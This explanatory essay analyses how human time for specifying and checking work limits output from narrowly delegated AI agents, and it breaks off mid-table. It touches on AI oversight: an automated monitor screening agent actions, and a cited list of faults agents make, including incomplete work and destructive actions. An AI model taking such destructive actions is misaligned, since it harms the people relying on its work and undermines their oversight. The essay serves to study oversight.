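# Human attention as a ceiling on narrowly scoped AI delegation

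## The argument that human attention limits narrow delegation

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out work step by step, using tools such as a code editor, a web browser or an email account. People who delegate to agents often keep each job small. They write instructions, let the agent run and review the results. Starting another agent is easy, so one person can have dozens at work, but the time that person has for writing instructions and reviewing results does not increase with the number of agents. Some AI companies and researchers now regard that time as the main limit on what agents can produce.

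Suppose someone keeps a software company's help pages up to date and gives agents one page at a time to correct. She spends 5 minutes defining each job: which page, which change in the product it has to reflect, which parts to leave alone. The agent works for half an hour. She then spends 7 minutes comparing the new page with the product. Each page costs her 12 minutes, so an eight-hour day with no meetings and no lunch holds 40 pages. Forty half-hour runs come to 20 hours of agent time, which three agents can supply. A fourth agent adds nothing, and neither does a faster one that finishes in 3 minutes, because the corrected pages still wait for her to read them. (The figures are illustrative.)

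### What the terms mean

Each help page is a narrow task, a piece of work with a stated result, limits and end point that a person defines before an agent starts. The 5 minutes go to the specification, in which a person defines the task well enough for an agent to do it. The 7 minutes go to the check, in which a person decides whether the result is acceptable. Review capacity is the reviewer time available per day at the depth of review the work requires. In the example it is 280 minutes, the time left in her day after she writes 40 specifications. The oversight ceiling is the most output that a given amount of human time can define and check at a stated depth, which for her is 40 pages.

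If she cut each check to 1 minute, she could get through 80 pages, but nobody can compare a page with a product in a minute, and approving a page without an examination that could have led to refusal is rubber-stamping. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension meaningless. They propose audits in which independent examiners ask the people responsible for AI research to explain it without AI help. They define their unit of work, the "contribution", by purpose and effect rather than size. A single contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs at once, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it. Narrow tasks should be treated the same way, because each act of defining and accepting uses up human time, however many agents worked in between.

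### How a mandate can be wide

An agent's mandate is what a person authorises it to do. A mandate can be wide in how long the agent works, what permissions it has, or how freely it can interpret the goal, and people often fail to distinguish the three.

Length is the easiest to measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before stopping. Among the longest-running sessions, which are not typical, that time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

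*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes personal agents that monitor the email and calendars of Anthropic's non-technical staff, compile to-do lists from their messages and brief them on coming meetings. Each briefing is a small task, but the agent needs access to a whole mailbox to write it. Permission to send mail as well would widen the agent's mandate further without making the task longer.

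Freedom to interpret the goal is harder to pin down, but a scale of automation levels from Epoch AI, a research organisation, helps. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that when AI "collaborates", it does large chunks of work under close human direction. At the next level, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The two levels differ in how much the agent has to decide for itself about what the person meant. In August 2026, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at the higher level.

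A mandate can be wide in one of these three ways and narrow in another. An agent that spends all night replacing an old product name on a thousand pages has a long job, but it has few permissions and nothing to interpret. An agent that pays an invoice finishes in seconds but holds a dangerous permission. "Make the help pages friendlier" could take ten minutes, but it leaves nearly everything open to interpretation. Anyone who concludes that people must give agents "wider" mandates therefore has to say which kind of width they mean.

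### Why people want narrow tasks

An agent with a narrow task follows a stated instruction instead of judging what its principal, the person it works for, would want. The principal can then check the result against the instruction. If she told the agent to leave a paragraph alone and it changed that paragraph, she can quickly see the error. When an agent with a broad goal does something unwelcome, she has to work out whether it misunderstood the goal, weighed her interests badly or pursued something else, and she may never find out. Stated limits also restrict the damage a single mistake can do.

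Narrowly scoped work still has to be checked. Bodkin and colleagues list faults that careless reviewers let through, including incomplete implementations and destructive actions. Some of these faults start with the person delegating, who may have left necessary context out of the specification. An agent that follows that specification exactly will reproduce the error, and only a check against what the person needed will reveal it.

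### The argument, step by step

The case of the help pages generalises into an argument with three premises and two conclusions.

1. Every task needs a person to define it and to check its result.
2. The human minutes per task have a floor. Below it, the specification leaves the agent guessing or the check cannot catch a fault.
3. Human time does not grow in the short run.
4. Therefore the number of tasks that people can delegate in a day has a cap: the human minutes available, divided by the floor.
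5. Therefore, once people reach the cap, output can grow only if each task gets bigger.

Premise 1 is partly a norm. Agents can run without anyone reading their results, so the premise holds only for people who want a human to vouch for each result before anyone relies on it. Someone willing to let some bad results through rejects the premise.

The floor in premise 2 holds even if people can understand all the work that agents produce. Researchers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI with limited human effort, have long worried about output beyond human comprehension. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before that point. Consistent with their view, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's workforce, that even non-technical employees would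 need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Much of that output is presumably ordinary prose and code that the reader can easily understand.

Premise 3 is safe to assume over a day or a quarter, but it is weak over several years because firms can hire more people. How much hiring helps depends on whether the new people can judge the work.

The step to conclusion 5 depends on an unstated condition. Bigger tasks raise output only if the human time they need grows more slowly than the tasks do. Suppose the help-page editor hands over ten pages at a time, and each batch takes her 50 minutes to define and 70 to check. She gets through four batches, or 40 pages, the same as before. If one instruction can cover all ten pages and each batch takes her 60 minutes in all, she gets through 80 pages. The pressure to hand over bigger tasks is therefore only as strong as the amount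 of human time saved, which may be slight where a careful check means reading every line.

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited the law when it reported that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The argument also assumes that human attention is scarcer than computing, which is not true everywhere. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes agents that investigate emails for a security product one message at a time, a very narrow task. The average covers 29 September to 28 October 2026. Checking every verdict at 7 minutes each would occupy about 1,135 full-time reviewers (an illustrative calculation, not the company's). But teams there define each kind of investigation once and a shared system launches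 every instance, so specifying the work takes almost no human effort per email. Abnormal AI says its bottleneck is the computing that runs the models, not human attention. These are the vendor's own figures, and a high count does not show that the verdicts are right. Still, the case suggests that Premise 1 applies most strongly to tasks that differ from one another, because each needs a fresh definition.

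### Which premise each proposed escape denies

People who think the ceiling can rise without wider mandates have four main proposals. Each is based on rejecting a different part of the argument, and each leaves some of the human work unchanged.

| Proposal | What it denies | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sample of results | That every task needs a check (premise 1) | A person still defines every task |
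| Add layers of reviewers | That human time cannot grow (premise 3) | Each task still costs somebody its minutes |
| Let AI systems review | That the checker has to be a person (premise 1) | A person still defines the task and has to know how far to trust the AI reviewer |
| Make checks cheaper | That the floor must stay where it is (premise 2) | A lower floor, and so a higher cap |

Specification time matters as much as checking time. If the help-page editor reads only one result in ten, her average check falls from 7 minutes to 0.7, but she still spends 5 minutes specifying each page. She reaches 84 pages a day, slightly more than double her previous output. Unless specifications can be written faster, she could not exceed 96 pages a day even if checking were perfect and took no time.

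Layers of reviewers need people to fill the lower layers, but the company with the best-documented use of agents has been hiring a smaller share of juniors. According to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. The technical teams still grew overall. The report cautions that agents arrived during rapid growth and reorganisation, so the figures can't establish that AI caused the drop. Even so, a firm that wanted many first-line human reviewers would probably be hiring more juniors.

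AI review already operates at a scale that people could not match. Raj reports that an automated monitor examines every action of the agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. The system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. This monitoring screens actions for danger. Deciding whether finished research or code is good enough to use is a separate job, and the 50 cases don't show how much time people spend on it.

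Better tools may well reduce the minutes each check takes, but building and looking after them uses some of the attention they are supposed to save. Wilmers and colleagues found employees building tools to make their agents' work visible and monitoring the pipelines in which agents run. The researchers call this "meta-work". Its share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

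### The scale in 2026

Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that, as of August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on that internal platform at any given time. The figure is one of the measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which aims to show outsiders how far AI is building its own successors and how well people oversee it.

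At the help-page figures of half an hour of agent time and 12 minutes of human time per job, 30,000 agents would finish 60,000 jobs an hour and need 12,000 people defining and checking work around the clock. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts Anthropic's entire staff at a little over 3,500. So the jobs must be much larger than half an hour, or many agents must work on a single job, or people must check most of the results much less closely than the help-page editor does. The published count is not enough to determine which of these is true, and all three may be.

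Wilmers and colleagues found that by August the agents that employees directed interactively were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. An agent hour here means time spent on computing and tool use, as the ixbt.com report points out, and not necessarily on useful work. The figure most relevant to the argument comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez, who reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. One employee described the experience as "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Some of those agents were no doubt waiting for somebody who had gone to lunch or forgotten about them, so the figure overstates the work lost, but it does show that the agents were seldom what held up the sessions.

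Yet Financial Express reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose about 5.1 times, while invoices processed per accounts-payable employee rose 1.4 times. Under a hard cap on the number of tasks, commits could rise fivefold only if engineers had started well below the cap. Otherwise, they must have spent less time on each commit, either because their tools improved or because they read the code less carefully, and a count of commits cannot distinguish the two.

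Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company that makes software and sells the agents being studied. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls agents made through its public API. Code also comes with automatic tests, which much other work lacks, so the minimum human attention needed to check work may be higher in law or medicine than these figures suggest.

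The supply of agents is set to grow much faster than any workforce. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, counting an agent as one continuously running session. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The estimate is projected from shipments of memory chips, and delays in building data centres could push it back. That would be between 1.4 and 7 full-time agent workers for each of the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, a range that includes the ratio at which Anthropic's staff already struggle to read what their agents produce. Li and Bye regard demand as the main uncertainty, since companies may not find enough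 work for so many agents. A shortage of people to define and check the work would be hard to distinguish from a shortage of demand, because agents would stand idle in both cases.

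## Amdahl's law and the arithmetic of the ceiling

In the 1960s, computer designers disagreed about whether to link many processors together or to build faster single ones. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, defended the single processor in a conference paper. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs went on managing data, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. Those instructions apparently had to run one after another. He thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit a machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors worked on the rest, and that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

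Amdahl's paper has no equations, and the formula now known as Amdahl's law came later. People who work with AI agents have adapted the formula, with the person who defines and checks the work in place of data management. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) compares himself to a lock in Python that only one thread can hold at a time. All his agents can run at once, but any work that needs his understanding has to wait for the lock.

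### How much faster one job can get

Let h be the human share, the fraction of a job's original time that still needs a person. Someone who does the whole job alone takes 1 unit of time. After she delegates it, her own part takes h. N agents split the rest evenly and finish it in (1 − h)/N. The speedup S(N) is the old time divided by the new:

S(N) = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/N)

Take a 60-minute job that still needs 12 human minutes, so that h is 0.2. Ten agents get through the other 48 minutes of work in 4.8 minutes, the job takes 16.8 minutes in all, and the speedup is 3.6. With 100 agents the job takes about 12.5 minutes and the speedup is 4.8. No number of agents brings the job below 12 minutes, so the speedup never exceeds 5, which is 1/h. (The worked figures here and below are illustrative unless a source is named.)

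An agent that works ten times as fast counts as ten agents in this formula, so a faster model runs into the same limit unless it also reduces the 12 minutes. *Amdahl's law for AI agents* (Mathews, 2026), a post on a database company's blog, gives the maximum speedup as twofold when the human share is 50%, tenfold at 10% and twentyfold at 5%.

Real teams of agents speed up less than Amdahl's law allows because they rarely divide work perfectly. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers assigned tasks to agents in advance and timed teams of different sizes. Even on highly parallel tasks, the speedup stayed significantly below Amdahl's limit. Teams gained almost no speed on tasks in which most steps depended on earlier ones. The experiment measured delays among the agents, and waiting for a person would add further delay.

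The human share can also be greater than 1. Someone doing a job herself needs no written specification, and she checks the work as she goes. When she delegates the job, specifying and checking become separate tasks. If a 10-minute job takes 12 minutes to define and check, h is 1.2 and she loses 2 minutes even if the agent finishes instantly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) explains a well-known trial this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on their own software projects, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. The developers took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and AI tools have improved a great deal since, so it is better evidence that the human share can exceed 1 than that it still does for similar work.

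### How many jobs fit in a day

Amdahl's law describes how much sooner a single job ends. Someone who delegates all day faces a different limit, the number of jobs she can define and check, as the help-page editor did at 40 pages. If she has a more realistic six hours, or 360 minutes, for this work, and each job takes 12 of them, the limit is

tasks per day = human minutes available / human minutes per task = 360 / 12 = 30

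The number of agents does not appear in the formula. If one agent needs 48 minutes per job, 30 jobs take 24 hours of agent time, which four agents supply in a six-hour day. According to Osmani, the throughput of the whole system equals that of the review step.

The speedup limit depends on the ratio of human time to original time, whereas the daily limit depends on human minutes alone. Suppose one job would take a person ten hours and another would take 15 minutes, and each needs 12 human minutes once delegated. The first can go up to 50 times faster and the second at most 1.25 times faster, yet a person can handle 30 a day of either. A manager can use the ratio to judge whether a particular job is worth delegating, and the human minutes to work out how many results a team can vouch for.

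For the 60-minute job, both calculations give a factor of 5. The editor finishes six jobs a day working alone and 30 by delegating. The speedup on a single job approaches 5 as she adds agents but never reaches it, because the agents are idle while she defines and checks the job. With a stream of jobs, four agents are enough to reach 5, since they can work on the next jobs while she checks the last one. That assumes jobs arrive evenly and she loses no time switching between them. In practice, queues and switching time keep her below 30 jobs a day.

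Companies meet the same limit in code review and elsewhere. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar obstacle outside engineering, where employees using AI produced far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company could pursue. Somebody has to choose among them, and the 12 minutes per job don't include the time spent choosing.

### Gustafson's reply

In 1988, John Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Serial work made up 0.4% to 0.8% of the work in each program, so Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016.

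He got these results by changing what he held constant. Researchers with a bigger machine seldom run the old problem faster. They run a larger problem in the same time, with a finer grid or more time steps. The parallel part of the work grows with the problem, but loading the program and moving data in and out take about as long as before. If s is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, then

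scaled speedup = N + (1 − N) × s

Scaled speedup grows linearly with the number of agents, N, and has no ceiling. Suppose a person spends 12 minutes of an hour defining and checking tasks, and ten agents each work for the other 48 minutes. Together they complete 492 minutes of work in 60 minutes, a scaled speedup of 8.2. With 100 agents, the speedup is 80.2.

But her 12 minutes now have to cover 80 hours of agent work. If that work is 100 narrow tasks of 48 minutes each, and each still takes her 12 minutes to define and check, she needs 20 hours. Her time has then grown in proportion to agent time, so Gustafson's premise fails and the ceiling is again a factor of 5. Gustafson offered the premise as a first approximation for physics simulations, and nothing in his argument implies that it holds for reading and judging other people's work.

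His reply still matters for two reasons. It moves attention from finishing existing work sooner to doing work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude, the company's AI model, delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. At 12 minutes each, 800 fixes would cost 160 hours of human time. That is a bargain against four years, but 8,000 fixes would cost ten times as much. (The real cost was probably lower, since fixes for one class of error can share a definition and perhaps a test.)

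The reply also implies that the ceiling would disappear for work that can grow without the human part growing. Much of the disagreement about delegation is about how common such work is.

### Liang's case that human effort grows with the task

Liang argues that it is rare, at least with present systems. He treats a task as a series of E small decisions. A decision is "novel" if the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants, and a fixed fraction ν of the decisions are novel. Human effort then has four components:

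- Specification. The person has to supply the answer to each novel decision, so this effort is about ν × E.
- Verification. Meaningful checking means inspecting at least some fraction of the output, and the output grows with E.
- Correction. Small errors accumulate and carry the agent away from what the person intended. To keep the drift within a tolerance, she has to step in at regular intervals, so the number of interventions is proportional to E.
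- Decomposition. She has to break the job into pieces that an agent can handle.

Each component is a constant times E, so their sum is too. Better agents reduce the constants. In Liang's simulations with 30% novel decisions, an ordinary agent left the person with 84% of the effort of deciding everything herself. A more capable agent, which got 70% of novel decisions right and caught most of its own mistakes, left her with 36%. If these figures are treated as human shares, the speedup limit rises from 1.2 to 2.8. Nearly all the remaining effort in the second case is specification, because the capable agent needs little correction but still has to be told what she wants. When 80% of decisions were novel, using the ordinary agent took almost twice as much human effort as doing the job alone.

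In the model, if all four constants are exactly zero, human effort does not depend on the size of the task, because the person gives one instruction and accepts one result. If any of them is above zero, effort grows in proportion to the task. The model allows nothing in between, such as a task four times as large needing only twice the effort. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

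He also acknowledges that he built the proportionality into the model. Adding four terms that each grow with E is, in his words, "essentially bookkeeping". The result follows from assuming that each decision takes a fixed amount of effort and that a constant fraction of decisions need a person. Effort grows in almost exact proportion to task size in his simulations, but this reproduces those assumptions and cannot count as evidence for them. The model is more useful as a list of the five conditions under which the ceiling holds.

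1. Decisions are independent of one another. If they are not, one high-level instruction can settle many later choices, as a house style settles the spelling of every page. Liang expects this to reduce specification by a possibly large factor while leaving growth close to proportional. But he concedes that it could produce the middle range his model rules out.
2. Each decision is either novel or routine. In practice an agent may guess right 70% of the time. That blurs the boundary, but as long as every decision has some fixed chance of needing a person, effort still grows with the number of decisions.
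3. Verification requires inspection. Automatic tests or formal proofs can break the link between the size of the output and the time it takes to check. Mathews describes an agent that carried a change through 67 files, including client libraries in ten programming languages, in 20 to 30 minutes. A suite of tests checked the result, and he spent a few minutes reviewing it. Somebody still had to design the change, so specification remained.
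4. People know what they want before the work starts. In exploratory work they often find out by reacting to partial results, which adds to human effort. If an agent pursued goals of its own, it would need no specification from anyone, but Liang leaves that case outside the model.
5. Agents do not learn during a task. If an agent learned so quickly that the chance of a novel decision fell in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the decisions so far, 1,000 decisions would need about 7 human answers. At a constant 10% they would need 100. Liang considers this the likeliest way for his thesis to fail, although in March 2026 he knew of no system that learned like this.

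The third condition already fails for much software, and the first fails wherever one definition covers thousands of similar cases, as in Abnormal AI's email investigations.

The constants may also fall faster than Liang suggests. In one version of the correction argument, the person steps in before the chance that every step since her last check was right drops below 80%. An agent that gets 90% of steps right needs her every 2 steps. At 99% the interval is 22 steps, and at 99.9% it is 223. Liang describes the benefit of better agents here as only logarithmic, but each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the interval about ten times as long. Her effort still grows in proportion to the length of the task, but the effort per step could soon become small enough that nobody minds.

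### Growth in volume against growth in capacity

Amdahl, Gustafson and Liang all ask how much human time a given amount of work requires. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, asks what happens as the amount of work keeps rising. He has in mind institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which must review whatever people submit. Let V be the number of items submitted in a period, L the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only if

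V × L ≤ C

This is the daily limit of 30 tasks in another form, with V as the number of tasks. The total work also depends on L, so limiting the number of items does not by itself limit the work. Naito divides L into three parts. A reviewer first recognises what kind of statement she is reading, such as a fact or an opinion, because each calls for a different standard. Then she judges it, and then she acts on the judgment, perhaps by drafting a rejection. More accurate AI mainly reduces the work of judging. The work of acting can grow with accuracy, because more acceptable items mean more follow-up.

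Now suppose that the load V × L grows by a rate g each year, like compound interest, while an institution adds the same number of reviewers every year. Let r be the number added each year as a fraction of the initial staff, and let k be initial capacity divided by initial load. The load reaches capacity at the time t when

(1 + g)^t = k × (1 + r × t)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t × ln(1 + g) = ln k + ln(1 + r × t)

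The left side rises in a straight line while the right side rises more and more slowly, so the two must meet, however large k and r are. With no hiring, r is 0 and t = ln k / ln(1 + g).

If its load grows 30% a year, an office with twice the capacity it needs today runs out after ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. That is the time the load takes to double, so doubling capacity at any point adds another 2.6 years. Hiring 10% of the initial staff every year extends the original 2.6 years to about 3.9, while halving the load's growth to 15%, with no hiring, extends it to about 5. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones the shortage by only 11.4 years, according to Naito, who concludes that institutions should limit the growth of intake. Capacity keeps up indefinitely only if it grows at the same compound rate as the load, which for human reviewers means a workforce growing 30% a year.

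In practice, a workload can grow more abruptly than it would at a steady annual rate. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. Trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. At 30% a year, a workload would take almost four years to grow that much.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and he has no direct evidence on whether the load per item is rising. His conclusions also depend on an open population of submitters whom the institution cannot control. A company that delegates to its own agents decides how many to start. The inequality still applies to it, but any compound growth comes from the company's own decisions. It may still choose to give its reviewers more work than they can check, perhaps because a competitor did so first.

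### Where the comparison with computers breaks down

In Amdahl's computers, the sequential instructions had to run in order on one processor, but different people can do most checks at the same time, because whether one help page is correct does not depend on whether the next one is. Ten people with 360 minutes each can handle 300 tasks a day. Only the steps within a task are serial, because the person has to define the task before the agent starts and cannot check the result until the agent has finished. Across many tasks, human attention is scarce but not serial, so an organisation can get more of it by adding people.

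Spreading work over more people takes more effort when tasks depend on each other, since people then have to keep their work consistent. Liang models a team working on one large job in which every member has to coordinate with the others and integrate the output of their agents. Without AI, the fastest team in his example has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that multiply each person's output by ten, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units. Completion time falls by less than half because the extra output makes integration harder. Liang chose the coordination overhead himself, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The mechanism does explain why an organisation might divide work into independent pieces, whose checks it can spread over many people with little extra coordination.

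A person can also skip a check, whereas a computer cannot skip an instruction and carry on as if it had run it. Suppose the editor with 360 minutes a day takes on 60 tasks instead of 30. At 5 minutes each, the specifications take 300 minutes. The remaining 60 minutes are enough for 8 full checks of 7 minutes, and the other 52 results go out unread. If one result in ten is faulty and a full check catches 80% of faults, escaped errors rise about ninefold, from 0.6 a day to about 5.4. Nothing in the system stops her, and the faults may surface months later or never. The daily limit therefore applies only to checked output, and total output can exceed it.

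*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this is the likely outcome. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep pushing down the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts push up the cost of verifying it. As the gap widens, companies have a growing incentive to deploy unverified work, and hidden risks build up while deployment continues at full speed. Osmani's experience is similar on a smaller scale, as he finds that trying to work past the limit leads to shallow reviews.

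Checks also differ from instructions in that a person can choose which results to check. If an agent produces 3,000 results a day and 1% are faulty, a person who checks 30 at random finds a faulty one about every three days. If an automatic screen makes faults ten times as common among the 30 she reads, she finds three a day in the same time. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) shows that screening adds a term to what the checks reveal, and that this term grows with the square root of the number of results screened, so screening four times as many can at most double it. When people check only a tiny fraction of the results, a large gain also requires a screen that gives a few results extreme scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gain grows only logarithmically. Even with screening, she has read only 30 results and cannot vouch individually for the others.

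The last difference is that the human share of delegated work depends on how large people make the tasks, while the overhead Amdahl measured had stayed at about 40% for a decade. The share varies because part of the human time is the same for every task and part grows with the task's size. Suppose every task takes a fixed 6 human minutes, plus 0.1 minute for each minute the work would have taken a person. The 60-minute job then takes 12 human minutes, as before. Someone with 360 minutes a day gets the following results.

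| Size of task (time for a person alone) | Human minutes per task | Tasks per day | Work completed per day | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 | 48 | 12 hours | 2 times |
| 1 hour | 12 | 30 | 30 hours | 5 times |
| 4 hours | 30 | 12 | 48 hours | 8 times |
| 16 hours | 102 | 3.5 | 56 hours | 9.4 times |

Larger tasks spread the fixed 6 minutes over more work, but the speedup can never exceed 10, because the human time that grows with task size always takes a tenth of the original time. Gustafson in effect assumes that this part is zero. Liang claims it stays above zero for any task that involves novel decisions. Mathews thinks teams can keep reducing it by turning each human correction into a test or a written rule, but he adds that they tend to then take on harder problems, which push the human share back up.

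Longer tasks and better tests strengthen each other's effect on output. If better tests cut the human time that grows with task length from 0.1 to 0.02 hours per hour of work, output on 16-hour tasks rises from 56 hours of work a day to about 229. On 15-minute tasks, the same tests raise output only from 12 hours to 14, because the fixed 6 minutes per task take up most of the human time.

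## How many agents one person can supervise at once

The daily limit on tasks does not determine how many agents a person should keep running while she defines and checks those tasks. If she runs too few, she has to wait for results, and if she runs too many, finished results sit unchecked. The number of agents she can keep usefully busy at once is called her fan-out, a term from research in the early 2000s on people who control several robots.

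### Neglect time and interaction time

A robot searching a building can usually drive some way by itself before it needs help. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. That is its neglect time, NT. Its interaction time, IT, is how long the person needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes up IT/(IT + NT) of her time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

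fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

With an AI agent, neglect time runs from an instruction until the agent finishes or gets stuck. Interaction time covers reading the result, judging it and writing the next instruction. Suppose an agent works unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's time. It needs her for 5 minutes in every 25, so she can keep five agents going. While she deals with one, the other four run, and the next finishes just as she is ready for it. She gets through 12 results an hour. A sixth agent would only join a line, because twelve interactions of 5 minutes already fill the hour. (Worked figures in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.)

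Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once, does not measure output. A supervisor who spends 5 minutes on each result can run five agents that each work for 20 minutes at a time. If a faster model did the same work in 5 minutes, her fan-out would fall to two, but she would still get through 12 results an hour.

### Tests with robots

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. People competed for cash prizes in groups of eight, each with 18 robots. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a better type bounced off and kept going, and the most capable planned a route around the obstacles within range of its sensors. All three types had the same controls.

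Each person had 18 robots but kept an average of only 1.5 active at once when the robots were simple, 2.9 when they bounced and 5.1 when they planned. With fewer obstacles, the average for planning robots rose to 9.1. Having fewer obstacles therefore raised the number of active robots at least as much as switching from bouncing to planning robots did.

Olsen and Wood could not time the interactions directly, because most of an interaction is thought, so they estimated interaction time by dividing the time a robot stayed active after a command by the measured fan-out. The result was almost the same for all three types of robot, between 2.8 and 3.1, as the formula predicts if the time a person spends on an interaction depends on the controls and not on the robot. They had originally tried to measure neglect time in advance by letting robots run and timing how long they kept going. Those figures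 were far too high, because users often redirected a robot before it reached a dead end and gave it short trips when they did not trust it with long ones. The same must be true of AI agents, so an agent that can work for three hours has a neglect time of ten minutes if its owner checks on it every ten minutes.

The effort per interaction was not quite constant, however. When Olsen and Wood sped up the bouncing robots fivefold, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the computed interaction effort also fell, from 3.5 to 2.5. They attribute the second drop to switching, since someone with fewer robots spends less time working out which one needs her and remembering what it was doing. This implies that each interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, so the formula overestimates how well one person can supervise many at once.

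Olsen and Goodrich suspected that regaining context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. A person returning to an AI agent has to recall its task, what she told it and what she had already ruled out before she can judge its work. If the agents differ, she also has to remember what each one is good at.

### Drones that nobody noticed

The formula assumes that the person attends to each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption for people supervising drones. A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she has not noticed that anything is wrong. Both delays lengthen the time it needs from her:

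fan-out = NT / (IT + waiting time) + 1

Twelve people, nine of them with some experience as pilots, supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Operators got different levels of help from the software. Some had only a table of times, others a visual timeline, and others a timeline with advice on avoiding busy periods. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

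Including the waiting times cut the estimated fan-out by 36% for the most automated version of the software and by as much as 67% for others. Cuts of that size would reduce the five agents in the example above to between 1.7 and 3.2.

Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Waiting counted as lost awareness only when a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, so these operators were not too busy to help. Some had forgotten to fire and left a drone circling, and others had let one fly into a danger zone. The group that received advice did worst at keeping track. They became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods that the software had predicted, while longer queues built up.

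Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising them. The type of delay they found may also be partly avoidable with AI agents, which can send a message when they finish or have a question. But an agent that has misunderstood its task will keep working on the wrong thing without sending a message.

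### Why a reviewer cannot be fully booked

A drone that waits may be shot down, whereas an AI agent can wait for hours with little harm. A reviewer could therefore start enough agents to always have something to check, but the results would then arrive late, and she would have had longer to forget what they were for.

The rotation of five agents works only if every run takes exactly 20 minutes and every interaction exactly 5. In practice, three results may arrive together after 15 minutes with none, and the reviewer cannot use the idle time to review them in advance.

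The simplest model of a queue shows how quickly delay builds up. Let S be the average time a check takes and ρ the load, meaning the share of the reviewer's time that the arriving work fills. A new result has to wait for those ahead of it. Their average number equals the rate at which results arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends in the system, which is its wait, W, plus its own check, S. Each takes S to clear, and the arrival rate times S is ρ, so

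W = ρ × (W + S), which gives W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × S

At 50% load, a result waits on average as long as one check takes. At 80% it waits four times as long, and at 95% it waits 19 times as long. A reviewer whose checks average 5 minutes handles 9.6 results an hour at 80% load and 11.4 at 95%, but the average wait rises from 20 minutes to 95. At 100% the queue grows without limit. The model assumes that results arrive at random and that checks vary widely in length. If every check took the same time, the waits would be half as long but would still rise steeply as the load approached 100%.

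This model suits someone who reviews work from colleagues, since they keep sending it when she falls behind. If she reviews only her own agents, her backlog is limited, because an agent waiting for her produces nothing new. The table shows what happens in this second case if runs average 20 minutes, interactions average 5 minutes, and both vary at random.

| Agents | Share of her time in use | Results per hour | Average wait per result |
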